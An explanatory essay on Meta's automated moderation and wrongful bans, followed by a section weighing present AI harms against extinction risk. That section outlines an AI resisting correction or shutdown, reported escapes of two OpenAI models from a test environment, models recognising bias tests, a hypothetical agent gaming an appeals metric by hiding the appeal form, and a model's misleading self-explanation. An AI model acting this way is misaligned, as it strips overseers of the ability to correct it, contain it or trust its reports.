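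Meta's *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine* emphasised what BSR had praised, such as a special operations centre whose staff included native speakers of Arabic and Hebrew. Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and to study another six. It rejected the remaining one, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media, according to Lawfare.

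In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it says it was following before the review. Since November 2024, a new system has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and sent them to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the change. Meta states that its response is not an admission that BSR's findings were correct.

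Meta dropped two recommendations that would have made its decisions easier to examine. One was to tell users more precisely how a post broke the rules when the violation counts against their account. Meta said it already does so in the vast majority of cases and other work had priority. The other was to measure how often posts attack particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. Without that measurement, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta protects some groups better than others.

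### Do newer language models do better?

General-purpose language models can follow a written definition of hate speech without training on labelled posts, and they contain more information about slang and history than older classifiers. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 600 ToxiGen statements about six groups. With three ordinary kinds of prompt, the model identified between 42% and 59% of the hateful statements. When it could consult a second copy of the model that had been given Wikipedia articles about the group concerned, the system identified 75%, and still classified about 97% of harmless statements correctly.

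That is a real improvement on a difficult dataset, but it would not solve the base-rate problem. If the system performed equally well on Twitter, where 0.29% of tweets were hateful, only about 7% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful. The simulated adviser also produces one opinion for a whole community, whereas the real members in Chance and colleagues' study often disagreed.

Tonneau and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on their real tweets, giving it a short definition of hate speech and one tweet at a time, with no information about the author or the conversation. Much like the older classifiers, it caught most of the hateful tweets only at very low precision. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and stronger models may recognise hints and dialect better. But no model can tell from the text alone whether a slur is reclaimed if that depends on who wrote it. A platform could also give the model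 the author's profile and earlier messages, as a human reviewer might see them, but this would mean letting software infer people's race or sexuality to judge their posts.

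## Account bans and unexplained decisions at Meta

In 2025 and 2026, Meta banned many people from Instagram and Facebook after accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. They denied the accusation, and Meta did not tell them which post had led to the ban. Some said that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. Over the same period, Meta moved much of its moderation from people to language models, which it says make fewer mistakes. The figures it has released do not show how many bans were wrong.

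### From ban to outcome

In May 2025 Instagram banned a former teacher from London for allegedly breaching its policy on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, which calls him Ryan (a pseudonym), reports that he was afraid the police would come to his door. He spent a month appealing, and in June a human moderator checked the case and confirmed the ban. At the end of July Instagram restored his account, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook too. He got Facebook back two days later but still had no access to Instagram when the BBC published his story.

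A 21-year-old Texan, whom the BBC calls Lucia, lost her account for just over two weeks on the same charge. She could only guess at the cause. She thinks she and a friend, also 21, look younger than they are, so a photo of them in bikini tops may have been the reason. Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case, again without an explanation.

Meta's notices cited a policy without identifying a specific post. One notice, sent to a paediatric nurse in California, gave the problem as "your account, or activity on it", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That could mean a photo, a comment or a private message, so she had nothing specific to dispute. Mackenzie Blake, a Maryland student who sometimes works at a preschool, asked Meta what she had done. She told WMAR-2 News that Meta refused to say, citing "privacy and security reasons".

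Moderation may correctly identify illegal material but ban the wrong person. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report on Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but none of this worked until the *Times* intervened. If the hackers had posted an illegal image, even a classifier that recognised every such image would have banned her.

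When Meta bans one account, the user can also lose others linked to it. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes how Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment-rental project because Meta had disabled the Facebook account linked to them. The email about the Facebook account gave no concrete reason. When he followed its link to appeal, he got a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any.

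### Why nobody knows how many bans were wrong

More than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans in 2025. A petition against the bans had over 36,000 signatures at the time and more than 65,000 by June 2026. Neither the contacts nor the signatures measure how many bans were wrongful. People can sign a petition without having lost an account, and someone whom Meta banned correctly may deny breaking the rules, but many wrongly banned people will never sign or contact a reporter. Meta often reversed the bans that journalists raised, but journalists tend to choose the most convincing cases, so these reversals are weak evidence about other bans.

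Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had banned some Facebook Groups by mistake, but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. Around that time, South Korean lawmaker Minhee Choi posted an explanation from Meta Korea that the company was conducting a global crackdown on sexual content involving minors. BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame* quotes her post. A crackdown would explain a sudden rise in bans, but the additional bans could be correct, wrong or a mix of both.

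Meta's own totals do not show how many bans were mistaken either. In July 2025 the company announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. An error rate of 1% would mean 6,350 wrongful removals, and a rate of 10% would mean 63,500. To find the actual rate, an independent reviewer would have to check a random sample of bans. Counting successful appeals would not be enough, because Meta can wrongly reject an appeal, as it did with Ryan's in June.

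For the same reason, nobody can say whether the bans fall unequally on different groups. Critics in Germany accuse Meta of censorship because many of the known cases involve queer or progressive accounts. Meta calls claims of political enforcement baseless. Settling the dispute would also require knowing how many comparable accounts Meta did not ban. The critics' suspicion is unproven but reasonable, because classifiers often misjudge harmless posts about minority groups.

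### The Oversight Board's first ban case

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds, has received complaints about bans since 2020. Its rules bar it from hearing appeals from people who have lost their accounts, so it first ruled on a ban only after Meta referred a case. The Board's decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 4, 2026), concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Two of his posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board judged these credible threats and upheld the permanent ban.

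The Board also criticised how Meta bans users more generally. The case drew more than 750 public comments, many from users who said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. The Board did not investigate these accounts individually, and it called the reports of instant refusals anecdotal, but the reports matched complaints the Board had been receiving for years.

Meta bans users in two ways. Under the strikes system, a user collects strikes for repeated violations and loses the account after reaching a set number. Each strike expires after a year. Under what the Board calls "one and done", a single severe violation is enough. Meta gives child sexual exploitation as an example, so a user it falsely accuses of this loses the account without any earlier warning.

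The Board found Meta's published rules scattered and sometimes contradictory. According to one page, users may face a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes; according to another, after ten. Instagram does not suspend users temporarily for violations. Meta told the Board that Instagram's only intermediate restriction is a block on live broadcasting, a feature available only to people with more than 1,000 followers. Meta had restricted the banned user in this way ten times, but he kept breaking the rules in ordinary posts. The Board suggested blocking such users from posting for a set period, which would be more likely to change their behaviour and less drastic than a ban.

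Meta told the Board that, for severe violations, it considers factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board thought these factors were so broad that two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same facts. It asked for more detailed criteria that still leave room for context.

Meta had also been slow to protect the journalist. Nobody there acted on the threats until she complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed a post that insulted her, but it identified the two threats only after she complained again. A system quicker to ban people would have helped her but would probably have led to more false accusations.

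The Board wrote that a second review of an appealed decision is not effective if it uses the same automated process. A model that wrongly bans 1,000 people will reject all 1,000 appeals if it receives the same inputs and behaves consistently. Any reversals would show only that its output is unstable. A useful appeal has to add something, such as the user's explanation, evidence of hacking or a different reviewer. The Board said that users should be able to give written reasons and that humans should review borderline cases, especially when one violation leads to a ban.

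The Board also said that platforms should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, and should publish the number of bans under each rule. These are guiding principles for the whole industry. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to answer within 60 days. The digital rights group SMEX and WMAR-2 News both call the principles recommendations, which makes them sound more demanding than they are. WMAR-2 News reported in June that Meta had not formally responded. Meta says on its account recovery site that it has updated its AI-powered recovery process to make appeals faster and more consistent. Greater speed and consistency would not help a user whom the process consistently misjudges.

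### Meta gives reviews to language models

Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta said in March 2026 it would soon rely less on outside companies that supply human moderators. Newer systems built on language models would take over much of the work. According to Meta, these systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. The company promised to put AI first only where it had beaten existing methods in every test. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI found more than twice as much forbidden content as people did, and its error rate was more than 60% lower.

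By June, language models had taken over half of all human review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta said that, on average, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and that cost was a main reason for it, which Meta denies.

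Some employees dispute the claim that quality has improved. One told the *Financial Times* that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that oversight was too weak for such a fast rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what staff told *The Guardian* in November, including that some teams had shrunk to half their former size and that the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English. Employees who are losing colleagues have a reason to criticise the replacement and see only part of a very large system, while Meta has a financial reason to praise the AI. Published test results would be better evidence than either side's claims.

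### What the test results leave out

Meta does not define the "rate of mistakes" that fell by more than 60%. It could mean the share of removals that were wrong, or the share of innocent posts that the system removed. In an invented example, human reviewers correctly remove 1,000 posts and wrongly remove 200. The AI makes twice as many correct removals and lowers the rate of mistakes by 60%.

| | Correct removals | Wrong removals |
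|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1,000 | 200 |
| AI, if the rate is the share of removals that are wrong | 2,000 | 143 |
| AI, if the rate is the share of innocent posts removed | 2,000 | 80 |

The AI is better on either definition, but the number of wrong removals falls by 29% on one and 60% on the other.

The 13% figure is an average over many kinds of violation. If the tests are comparable, a fall of more than 60% for adult solicitation means other categories improved much less, and some may have become worse. Meta has released no separate result for child exploitation or account bans. The average also gives the same weight to deleting a holiday photo as to falsely accusing someone of exploiting a child.

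A system with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it makes more decisions. Suppose people review a million posts and get 50,000 wrong. With 13% fewer mistakes, a model would get 43,500 wrong. If the model's lower cost led Meta to review two million posts, the model would make 87,000 mistakes, though it would also catch more forbidden content.

Meta compares the AI with its most experienced reviewers, but the models learned from past human decisions. As with COMPAS and arrest records, this comparison cannot reveal mistakes that the models copied from their training data.

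Meta told the *Times* that its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases don't show how well the new models work, and Meta has not shown how often the new models ban people wrongly. The Board's co-chairs welcomed the possible benefits of the change but asked Meta to publish its tests, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

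### How one mistake spreads

Meta removes some posts without making a new judgment about them. A Media Matching Service bank is a collection of images that Meta has already decided to forbid. When a user uploads a picture, software compares it with the bank and can remove it automatically if it matches. Reviewers then don't have to judge the same image thousands of times, but if someone adds an image to the bank by mistake, the software can wrongly remove every post that contains it.

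In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating another figure with batons. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of images for automatic removal, so its software removed this post and others that contained the image. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

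Reviewers reached the right answer on almost every appeal. But each successful appeal restored only one post, so the software kept removing the cartoon when other people shared it. If Meta had rechecked the image after ten successful appeals, it could have prevented most of the other removals.

The Board asked Meta to limit how long an image wrongly added to a bank can stay there after someone identifies it for another review. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was starting to test a "hygiene sweep" that would use patterns in appeals to find the source of repeated mistakes. The sweep addresses the right problem, but it depends on users appealing and on reviewers judging the appeals correctly. A user who does not know which post led to a ban cannot tell whether a bank, a classifier or a person was responsible, or whether other people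 have lost their accounts over the same image.

### The experience of 2020

Platforms had already tried replacing reviewers with software when the Covid-19 pandemic sent moderators home. YouTube chose to remove more videos and accept more mistakes. It reported removing 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and the number of videos restored rose from about 41,000 to about 160,000, or from a quarter of appeals to half. Fewer than 3% of removals were appealed, so the total number of mistakes was probably higher. YouTube later brought back more human review.

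YouTube also limited the harm to users by generally not giving them strikes for videos that software had removed without human review, unless it was highly confident that the video broke the rules. Without a strike, a user whose video was wrongly removed lost that video but came no closer to losing the account. Users whom Meta bans for a single violation do not have this protection.

At Meta, the same shift seems to have left more harmful material online. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reports that Australia's online safety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said her agency saw a 600% increase in illegal and harmful content on Facebook and Instagram during the pandemic. Meta told her agency that AI was still very imperfect and that people had to stay involved. The increase may have had other causes, such as people spending more time online. Today's language models are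 far more capable than the classifiers of 2020, so they may not fail in the same way, but the precedent shows why a platform should measure wrongful removals and missed abuse separately.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users rights that Meta's own rules do not guarantee. Article 17 requires a platform to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, the role of automation and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which cannot be fully automated. Users can then go to a certified dispute body, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

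Ströbele Romero reports that Meta frequently tells German users only that they broke "a" guideline, without saying which. The Hamburg arts platform PRAZZLE Arts lost its Instagram page without an explicit reason. Its founder, Ann Austin, paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to human support, but she spoke to a person only once, and that person could not help. Meta says that its explanations comply with the Act. It did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether a person is certain to review each appeal, although it had said in March that people make the final decision on appeals against bans. Users cannot prove that nobody read their appeal, even when an almost instant refusal suggests it.

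In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was breaking the law on complaints, because Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal. Meta disagreed. Someone in Athenia Rodney's position would need to provide an explanation or evidence to show that hackers had taken over the account.

Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often they may err. The largest platforms have to break these down by EU language. The Act itself does not say how to calculate an error rate. If 1,000 of a platform's 10,000 bans are wrong, the true error rate is 10%. If 300 of the wrongly banned users appeal and 150 win, a platform that counted only successful appeals would report 1.5%.

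Since September 2023 the largest platforms have also had to send their statements of reasons to a public database. Outsiders can use it to count decisions by platform, type and stated reason, but they cannot check whether a decision was right, because the entries leave out the post itself and any personal data. In a study published in 2025, Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci compared 353 million entries, which eight social media companies submitted in the first 100 days, with the companies' own transparency reports. They found substantial inconsistencies, most of all at X. Where the two records of the same decisions disagree, at least one is unreliable, and nobody outside the company can tell which. The study covers an early period, and the companies may have improved their reporting since.

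### The case for automation

Meta handles billions of pieces of content, far more than people could review. Software can act within seconds, while a threat or an abusive video can spread widely before a moderator sees it. Automation also spares reviewers from some of the worst material. The Board's co-chairs accept these benefits and add that language models could give users better explanations and improve moderation in languages with few human reviewers.

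Failing to remove abuse can do more harm than a wrongful ban. In July 2026 the Indian government ordered Instagram to disable adverts promoting child sexual abuse material. Meta replied that it had already found and disabled several of them, and that it had automatically removed more than 4 million suspicious accounts worldwide in the previous year, according to *Meta Removes Child Abuse Ads After Government Notice* (2026). The BBC had reported one advert to Instagram that showed a distressed-looking girl with wording indicating sexual abuse. Instagram replied within 24 hours that the advert did not break its rules, according to Eastern Eye. Meta reviews adverts mainly with automated technology, so the case supports improving detection but not relying on software alone.

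The danger to children justifies suspending an account at once on fairly weak evidence, but not making the ban permanent on the same evidence. After a suspension the suspected abuser no longer has access, so a careful review by a person adds little risk and can correct a false accusation. Meta could give the user the date and type of the post and say whether it appeared in public or in a private message, even though it cannot send back an illegal image and naming the post could help some offenders learn how to avoid detection. These details would have let Lucia check whether the bikini photo was the problem, and might have shown Rodney that someone else had posted the material.

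## Whether present harms or long-term risks deserve priority

Risk scores, hiring software and moderation systems already harm some of the people they assess. Some AI researchers also warn that more capable systems could one day kill everyone. Critics reply that these warnings distract the public and lawmakers from present harms. Experiments and policy records give little support to this claim, but they do not settle how to divide money and effort between present harms and long-term risks.

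### The distraction argument

In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Talk of extinction attracts a great deal of attention.
2. Attention is limited, so talk of extinction leaves less of it for present harms.
3. Governments and funders neglect harms that get little attention.

Therefore, talk of extinction causes governments and funders to neglect present harms.

The second premise, that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms, is the weakest. Attention to extinction has to displace something, but it might displace sport or tax policy instead of algorithmic bias. Fear of one danger from AI could even make people more alert to others.

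Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the linguist Emily Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that present harms deserve priority. They list harms that AI tools already cause, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They object to a 2023 statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that hundreds of industry leaders signed. In their view, AI companies justify such warnings with poor research that will "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their case rests partly on the claim that language models cannot reason, which now looks weak because GPT-5 applied a legal rule correctly in all 200 runs of Posner and Saran's car accident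 case.

Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, disputes which danger should be called existential. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that she once asked Elon Musk whether climate change was the real existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. His answer explains why he uses the word only for AI, but a danger can deserve priority without threatening everyone. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, extends the criticism to data centres and military AI.

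The research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes a more moderate position. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the group takes long-term risks seriously, but they reject a debate centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. They argue that people who treat AGI as inevitable ask how to control it and stop asking whether anyone should build it. They also argue that cooperation between the two camps breaks down when one side holds that preventing extinction outweighs everything else, because present harms could then never take priority.

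### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics often add that AI companies profit from warnings about long-term risks. Whether companies profit is a separate question from whether the warnings are true or whether they distract people from present harms.

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says that technology executives market their products as "superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She accuses them of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws, and calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss, because profits continue if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about them if it does not. A rule against biased hiring tools,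 by contrast, would cost vendors money now.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt that warnings of existential risk are a business strategy. Tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products, and a company that calls its own product potentially lethal invites regulation. Many signatories of the 2023 statement were academics and others with no stake in an AI company. OpenAI whistleblowers have also alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would make little sense if such warnings helped its business.

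Both accounts could be partly right. An executive can gain from vague talk about powerful future systems and still resist a specific rule or complaint. Companies can also benefit from the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a version of it when he said that current problems deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta's interests don't make him wrong, and the same standard should apply to people who warn of extinction.

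### What extinction headlines did to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the argument on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about either present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the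 extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

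An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The headlines made people more worried about extinction. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not appear again in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

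The experiment has an important limit even as a test of opinion. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could give both a high score, but a legislature with time for one bill has to choose. Reading five headlines also influences people much less than years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

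### Laws, budgets and research money

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that Hoes and Gilardi's study leaves open whether talk of extinction affects institutions, because a survey experiment does not measure budgets, laws or research funding.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for cases where concern about long-term risks had drawn attention away from present harms, and found few. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor later revoked, covered bias, fraud and job losses. The clearest example of attention shifting to long-term risks is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risks concerned extreme dangers. Swoboda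 and colleagues answer that an international meeting will naturally favour global problems, just as a climate summit concentrates on warming rather than local air pollution.

They also report that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. This raised its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

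This evidence is only suggestive. ChatGPT increased public and funder interest in everything to do with AI, so spending on present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction, which nobody can test. Most of the evidence also dates from 2023 and 2024, but later events do not fit the distraction argument any better. The federal retreat from disparate impact in 2025 was a serious setback for people challenging biased hiring software, but it applied to civil rights enforcement in general. In New York, algorithmic decisions became an enforcement priority while warnings of extinction were reaching a larger audience than ever.

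*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic, who wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He considered one version about individual opinion and another about the groups that lobby for policy, and thought the evidence supported neither. He said the camps had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

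Attention to present harms could also distract people from long-term risks. Hoes and Gilardi's main comparison did not test whether reading about bias makes people less worried about extinction, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that such distraction occurs in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They want governments to reduce catastrophic risk, but when they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and those about extinction had the least. They therefore advise campaigners to talk about everyday harms to build support for regulation of every kind. Campaigners who follow this advice could still win laws that protect children from chatbots but do nothing about more powerful systems.

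### The case for putting long-term risk first

Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways in which AI might cause extinction. People could misuse it, for example to design a pathogen. In one experiment, researchers took an AI system built to find medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The other possibility is an AI that pursues goals harmful to people. The argument for this has several steps:

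1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so the goal they give an AI may differ from the one they intended.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and acquires resources, so a capable AI is likely to seek both.
3. An AI that can improve its own abilities might quickly surpass human intelligence.
4. When people notice the mistake and try to correct the AI or switch it off, it may resist, and by then it may be able to succeed.

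Each step can be disputed, and the third is especially speculative. But if the conclusion has even a modest chance of being true, its scale matters. Suppose a foundation can use a grant either to save 100,000 people for certain or to slightly reduce the chance of extinction. The table gives the average number of lives the second option would save.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Counting the 8 billion people alive | Also counting a trillion future people |
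|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | about 10,000 |

The second option comes out better in only one of the four cases. Loi and colleagues object to this kind of calculation because the probabilities are guesses, and because a large enough future population can outweigh any present concern. They add that the method cannot account for rights, which many moral views forbid governments to violate even to improve the total.

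These objections are strong against tiny probabilities, but many of those now giving warnings believe the danger is large and near. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, supported him, estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. If the chance were 10%, reducing it to 9.99% would save an average of 800,000 people who are already alive, which would be enough to put extinction first without counting future generations.

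The estimate is still a personal judgment. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, against about a million for a similar warning by another Anthropic researcher in February. Lichtenberg points out that a belief can spread through repetition whether or not it is true, so the larger audience does not make Coxon more credible. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists assumed the people building AI must know best. Expertise in building AI does not by itself make someone good at predicting how societies will respond to it. Swoboda and colleagues note that leading experts disagree so widely about the risk that at least some must be badly wrong.

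Events are better evidence of risk than estimates. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. If the reports are right, the escape shows that developers can lose control of where a system operates. That makes the danger harder to dismiss as imaginary, although it does not show that AI will try to kill anyone.

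Another reason to give extinction special weight is that it is irreversible. Swoboda and colleagues write that humanity would probably have only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent AI. By contrast, legislators can amend a weak audit law, and Meta can restore an account. Some present harms, such as years spent in prison, are also permanent for the person who suffers them, but a society that survives can avoid repeating them.

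Whether long-term risk is neglected depends on the comparison. Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's funding of AI safety research at $336 million. That is far more than DAIR received from the Ford Foundation, but only about 1% of the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in 2023, a figure Swoboda and colleagues cite. Enforcement against present harms is also weak. New York, for example, failed to look beyond the employers that had published audits. Neglect is therefore a reason to spend more on both problems, but it does little to show which deserves priority.

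### Are these two separate problems?

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that researchers were wrong to see present harms and long-term risks as disconnected. Policies and partnerships developed for present problems could shape how people handle later ones. Researchers who work on present harms could in turn use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who study long-term risks.

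Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and argued that the two labels mix up four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. Applying their scheme gives roughly these results:

| Concern | AI required | Duration of effects | Certainty | Extremity |
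|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in COMPAS errors | Existing | Months to years for each defendant | Well documented | Serious for individuals |
| Many employers sharing a few screening models | Existing | Possibly whole careers | Partly documented | Large part of the labour market |
| AI-assisted pathogen | Existing or somewhat better | Possibly permanent | Uncertain | Possibly millions of deaths |
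| Superintelligence that escapes control | Far more advanced | Permanent | Very uncertain | Everyone |

People who think only in terms of two camps can easily overlook the second row because it involves existing technology but may have lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices caused by current algorithms could lead to inequality that later generations cannot reverse.

People who prioritize present harms and people who prioritize long-term risks fail to address each other's arguments because they differ on both values and facts. Someone who thinks society should help its worst-off members first may choose to work on bias however likely extinction is. Someone who expects rapid progress in AI will think there is less time to prepare for advanced systems. Evidence can settle the disagreement about the pace of progress, but not the one about whom to help first.

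Expert opinion does not divide neatly in two either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 27% of lists, followed by concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). All three were chosen more often than the 12.5% expected if experts had picked at random, but none came close to a majority.

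Present harms might also make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity's survival. Loi and colleagues suggest one route, in which rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against a global danger. This route is plausible, but neither work estimates how likely it is. Preventing catastrophe is also a poor reason to correct a defendant's risk score, which a court should do even if the error doesn't affect humanity's future.

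The two camps may not need to agree on any of this. *Bridging the gap* proposes what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, a law that gave independent auditors access to a company's test results could appeal both to someone worried about biased hiring and to someone worried about losing control of AI.

### The same faults on a larger scale?

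Proxies, opacity and poor robustness appear in both debates, and the resemblance is closest for proxies. COMPAS predicts arrests as a proxy for crime, and the first step of the extinction argument is that people will give an AI a goal that only approximates what they want. Swoboda and colleagues cite King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

A more capable system could exploit a bad proxy in ways that COMPAS cannot. COMPAS only reports a score, and has no means of causing more arrests to make its predictions come true. Suppose a company told an AI agent to reduce the number of successful appeals against its moderation decisions. The agent could do this by improving the decisions, but making the appeal form harder to find would also work and might be easier.

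Opacity in a tool like Northpointe's is only partly the same problem as opacity in a large language model. A court could order Northpointe to reveal its formula, but even the developer of a large language model may not know why it gave an answer. The model's own explanation can be misleading, as when GPT-4o never mentioned the sympathy that had influenced its answers. Disclosure laws can end secrecy, but finding out why a model gave an answer requires scientific progress.

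Robustness failures may be the most useful warning. When researchers asked the résumé-screening models what a simple bias test was for, the models usually recognised it, which illustrates a problem for any safety test. If a system can tell it is being tested, its good behaviour may not continue after the test. This could leave bias undetected in hiring, and it could invalidate the main evidence for the safety of a system able to act on its own over long periods.

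Success in correcting biased scores is weak evidence that people could correct a superintelligent AI. A résumé screener has no goals of its own, and Amazon's model did not resist when the company abandoned it, whereas the extinction argument depends on a system that would resist.

Institutions also cause much of the harm in the present cases. Meta's users could not answer an accusation because the company would not identify the post, and a more accurate model would not have changed that. A developer could solve every technical problem of controlling AI and still sell the system to an employer who gives rejected applicants no reasons.

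Some critics conclude that human failings are the real danger in both debates and that fixing them would make separate work on superintelligence largely unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues agree that better institutions would reduce many serious risks, but reply that people may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also see a conflict over technical work, because removing bias from training data could help with present harms but be useless against an AI with dangerous goals.

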